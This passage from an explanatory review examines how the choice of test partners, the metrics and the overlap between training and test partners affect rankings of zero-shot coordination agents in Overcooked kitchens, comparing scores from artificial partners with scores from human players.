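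Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to test agents with one another. Ni and colleagues define *inter-algorithm cross-play* as pairing two agents trained with different algorithms and averaging the score over both ways of assigning them to the game's two positions. This makes it harder for an agent to do well just because its partner learned the same habits.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues object that such tests are often unfair because the test partners may include an algorithm's own agents or agents it trained with. Removing them creates another problem, because each algorithm then faces a different test. Suppose there are three algorithms, one of them produces agents that nobody can work with, and no algorithm plays with its own agents. Each of the two good algorithms then gets one good partner and one bad one, while the bad algorithm gets two good partners.

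### How the test set changes the ranking

The game with actions A, B and C shows how easily a ranking can change. A best response earns 10 with a partner that always plays A, and 6 with one that always plays B or always plays C. The table compares an ego agent that always plays A with one that always plays C.

| Measure | Ego agent always plays A | Ego agent always plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Return with partners A, B and C | 10, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 6 |
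| Average return | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Average return if the set has two copies of partner A | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Average return if the set has two copies of partner B | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Worst-case return | 0 | 4 |
| Average best-response proximity | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Worst-case regret | 6 | 6 |

The two agents tie on average return, but adding a duplicate of one partner to the test set can put either agent ahead. The agent that always plays C does better on worst-case return and best-response proximity, and the two tie on worst-case regret. A paper could therefore honestly report either agent as better, or a tie, depending on the test partners and the metric.

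Wang, Chuang and colleagues saw something similar with real agents. In Coordination Ring, they tested CooT and three alternatives, including a clone trained to copy best responses. They used three sets of partners, one selected for diversity and two chosen at random.

| Average return | Diverse set | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
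| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| Clone | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |

These tests don't establish which of the top three methods is best in this kitchen, although the team describes the results as stable. The clone came last each time, but CooT came third, second and first, and HSP went from first to third. Training runs of the same method also varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 13 points.

The way a team averages the scores can hide failures too. ZSC-Eval reports the *interquartile mean*, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, to limit the effect of flukes. If an agent scores 0.8 with 15 partners and zero with the other five, its interquartile mean is 0.8, the same as if it had scored 0.8 with all 20. Its ordinary mean is 0.6 and its worst score is zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half of the scores,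 but that may not reveal the worst partners either. If a team reports only the score with the worst partner, a single badly made partner can decide the ranking.

### Partners that nobody can score with

Best-response proximity causes problems when the best response earns little or nothing. Wang, Chuang and colleagues list the best response's return with each of their 55 test partners, and it is zero for three of them, one each in Bothway Coordination, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages. The team leaves these three partners out of the proximity score because including them would mean dividing by zero.

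That is sensible if no agent could do well with those partners. But the best responses are trained agents, and a score of zero may just mean that training failed. The test could then lose a partner because its unusual routine was too hard to learn, which is the kind of partner a good test should keep. ROTATE found that retraining a best response could raise its score considerably, so it would be worth retraining before dropping a partner.

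Leaving partners out can also make averages hard to interpret. In Bothway Coordination, the best responses average 96 points over all ten partners, but CooT's reported average return is 101.9. Either the reported average also leaves out the partner with a zero, or some of the best responses weren't optimal.

Partners with low but positive returns cause a milder version of the problem. In Coordination Ring, the best response earns 40 points with one partner and 140 with another. One extra soup, worth 20 points, raises the proximity score by 0.5 with the first partner but only 0.14 with the second. If the best response averaged 2 points, or one soup in ten games, an agent that delivered one soup in five games would score 2.0, twice the supposed maximum. Publishing the raw returns alongside the ratios, as Wang, Chuang and colleagues do for the best responses, lets readers check for this.

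### When training and test partners come from the same generator

One explanation for HSP's strong results in ZSC-Eval is that HSP trains its ego agent partly with partners that resemble the test partners. Both sets of partners have private preferences for certain events and are made in nearly the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and point out that ZSC-Eval restricts the preferences more tightly and selects partners differently, but HSP's training partners are still more like the test partners than the other methods' are.

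CooT also learned from partners of this type, so its designers checked whether the training and test partners overlapped in Coordination Ring. They paired best responses to the training partners with the test partners, and vice versa. These pairs scored poorly, which is good evidence that the two sets were not near-copies, and memorising the training responses would not have been enough to pass the test.

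Their other check is less convincing. They compared action probabilities in 10,000 random game states and found that the training partners were further from the test partners than a random policy was. But a random policy gives some probability to every action, so it always partly overlaps with any other policy. Two skilled cooks who make definite but different choices will often be further from each other on this measure than from a random policy, even if they need the same kind of help.

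### Do artificial partners predict results with people?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their rankings with results from 145 people, each of whom played 14 games of about a minute with seven agents in two kitchens. They report the agreement for five of the agents as a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

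| Test partners | Agreement with people in Coordination Ring | Agreement with people in Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model of human play | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Self-play agents | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only one in 24 random rankings of five agents would have a correlation of 0.9 or more, so ZSC-Eval's results are unlikely to be due to chance. But they cover only two kitchens, and in Coordination Ring the model of human play did equally well. The self-play agent also ranked last with every set of partners, which makes all the correlations look better. Without that agent, ZSC-Eval's correlations are 0.8 and 1.0, while the correlation for self-play partners in Counter Circuit falls to −0.8.

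The CooT experiments produced a very different result in Coordination Ring. Thirty-six people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents.

| Agent | Return with artificial partners | Return with people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Clone | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP had the highest average with the artificial partners and the lowest with people, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. The exact figure means little because there are only four agents, and three of them almost tied in the first column. But HSP's drop is hard to dismiss because it also fell in Coordination Ring in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study, from second with artificial partners to third with people. MEP, whose training partners have no such preferences, beat HSP with people in both studies. These results would be expected if sharing a generator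 with the test set had raised HSP's score, although HSP came first with both kinds of partner in Counter Circuit.

Sharing a generator can't be the full explanation, because CooT also trained with partners of this type and did best with people. Half of the participants chose it as the best agent. One likely reason is that CooT could use what it had learned in earlier rounds with the same person. People were also adapting, whereas the artificial partners followed fixed policies. One participant complained that CooT blocked the way at first, then described splitting the work, with the participant supplying the onions and CooT taking the soup.
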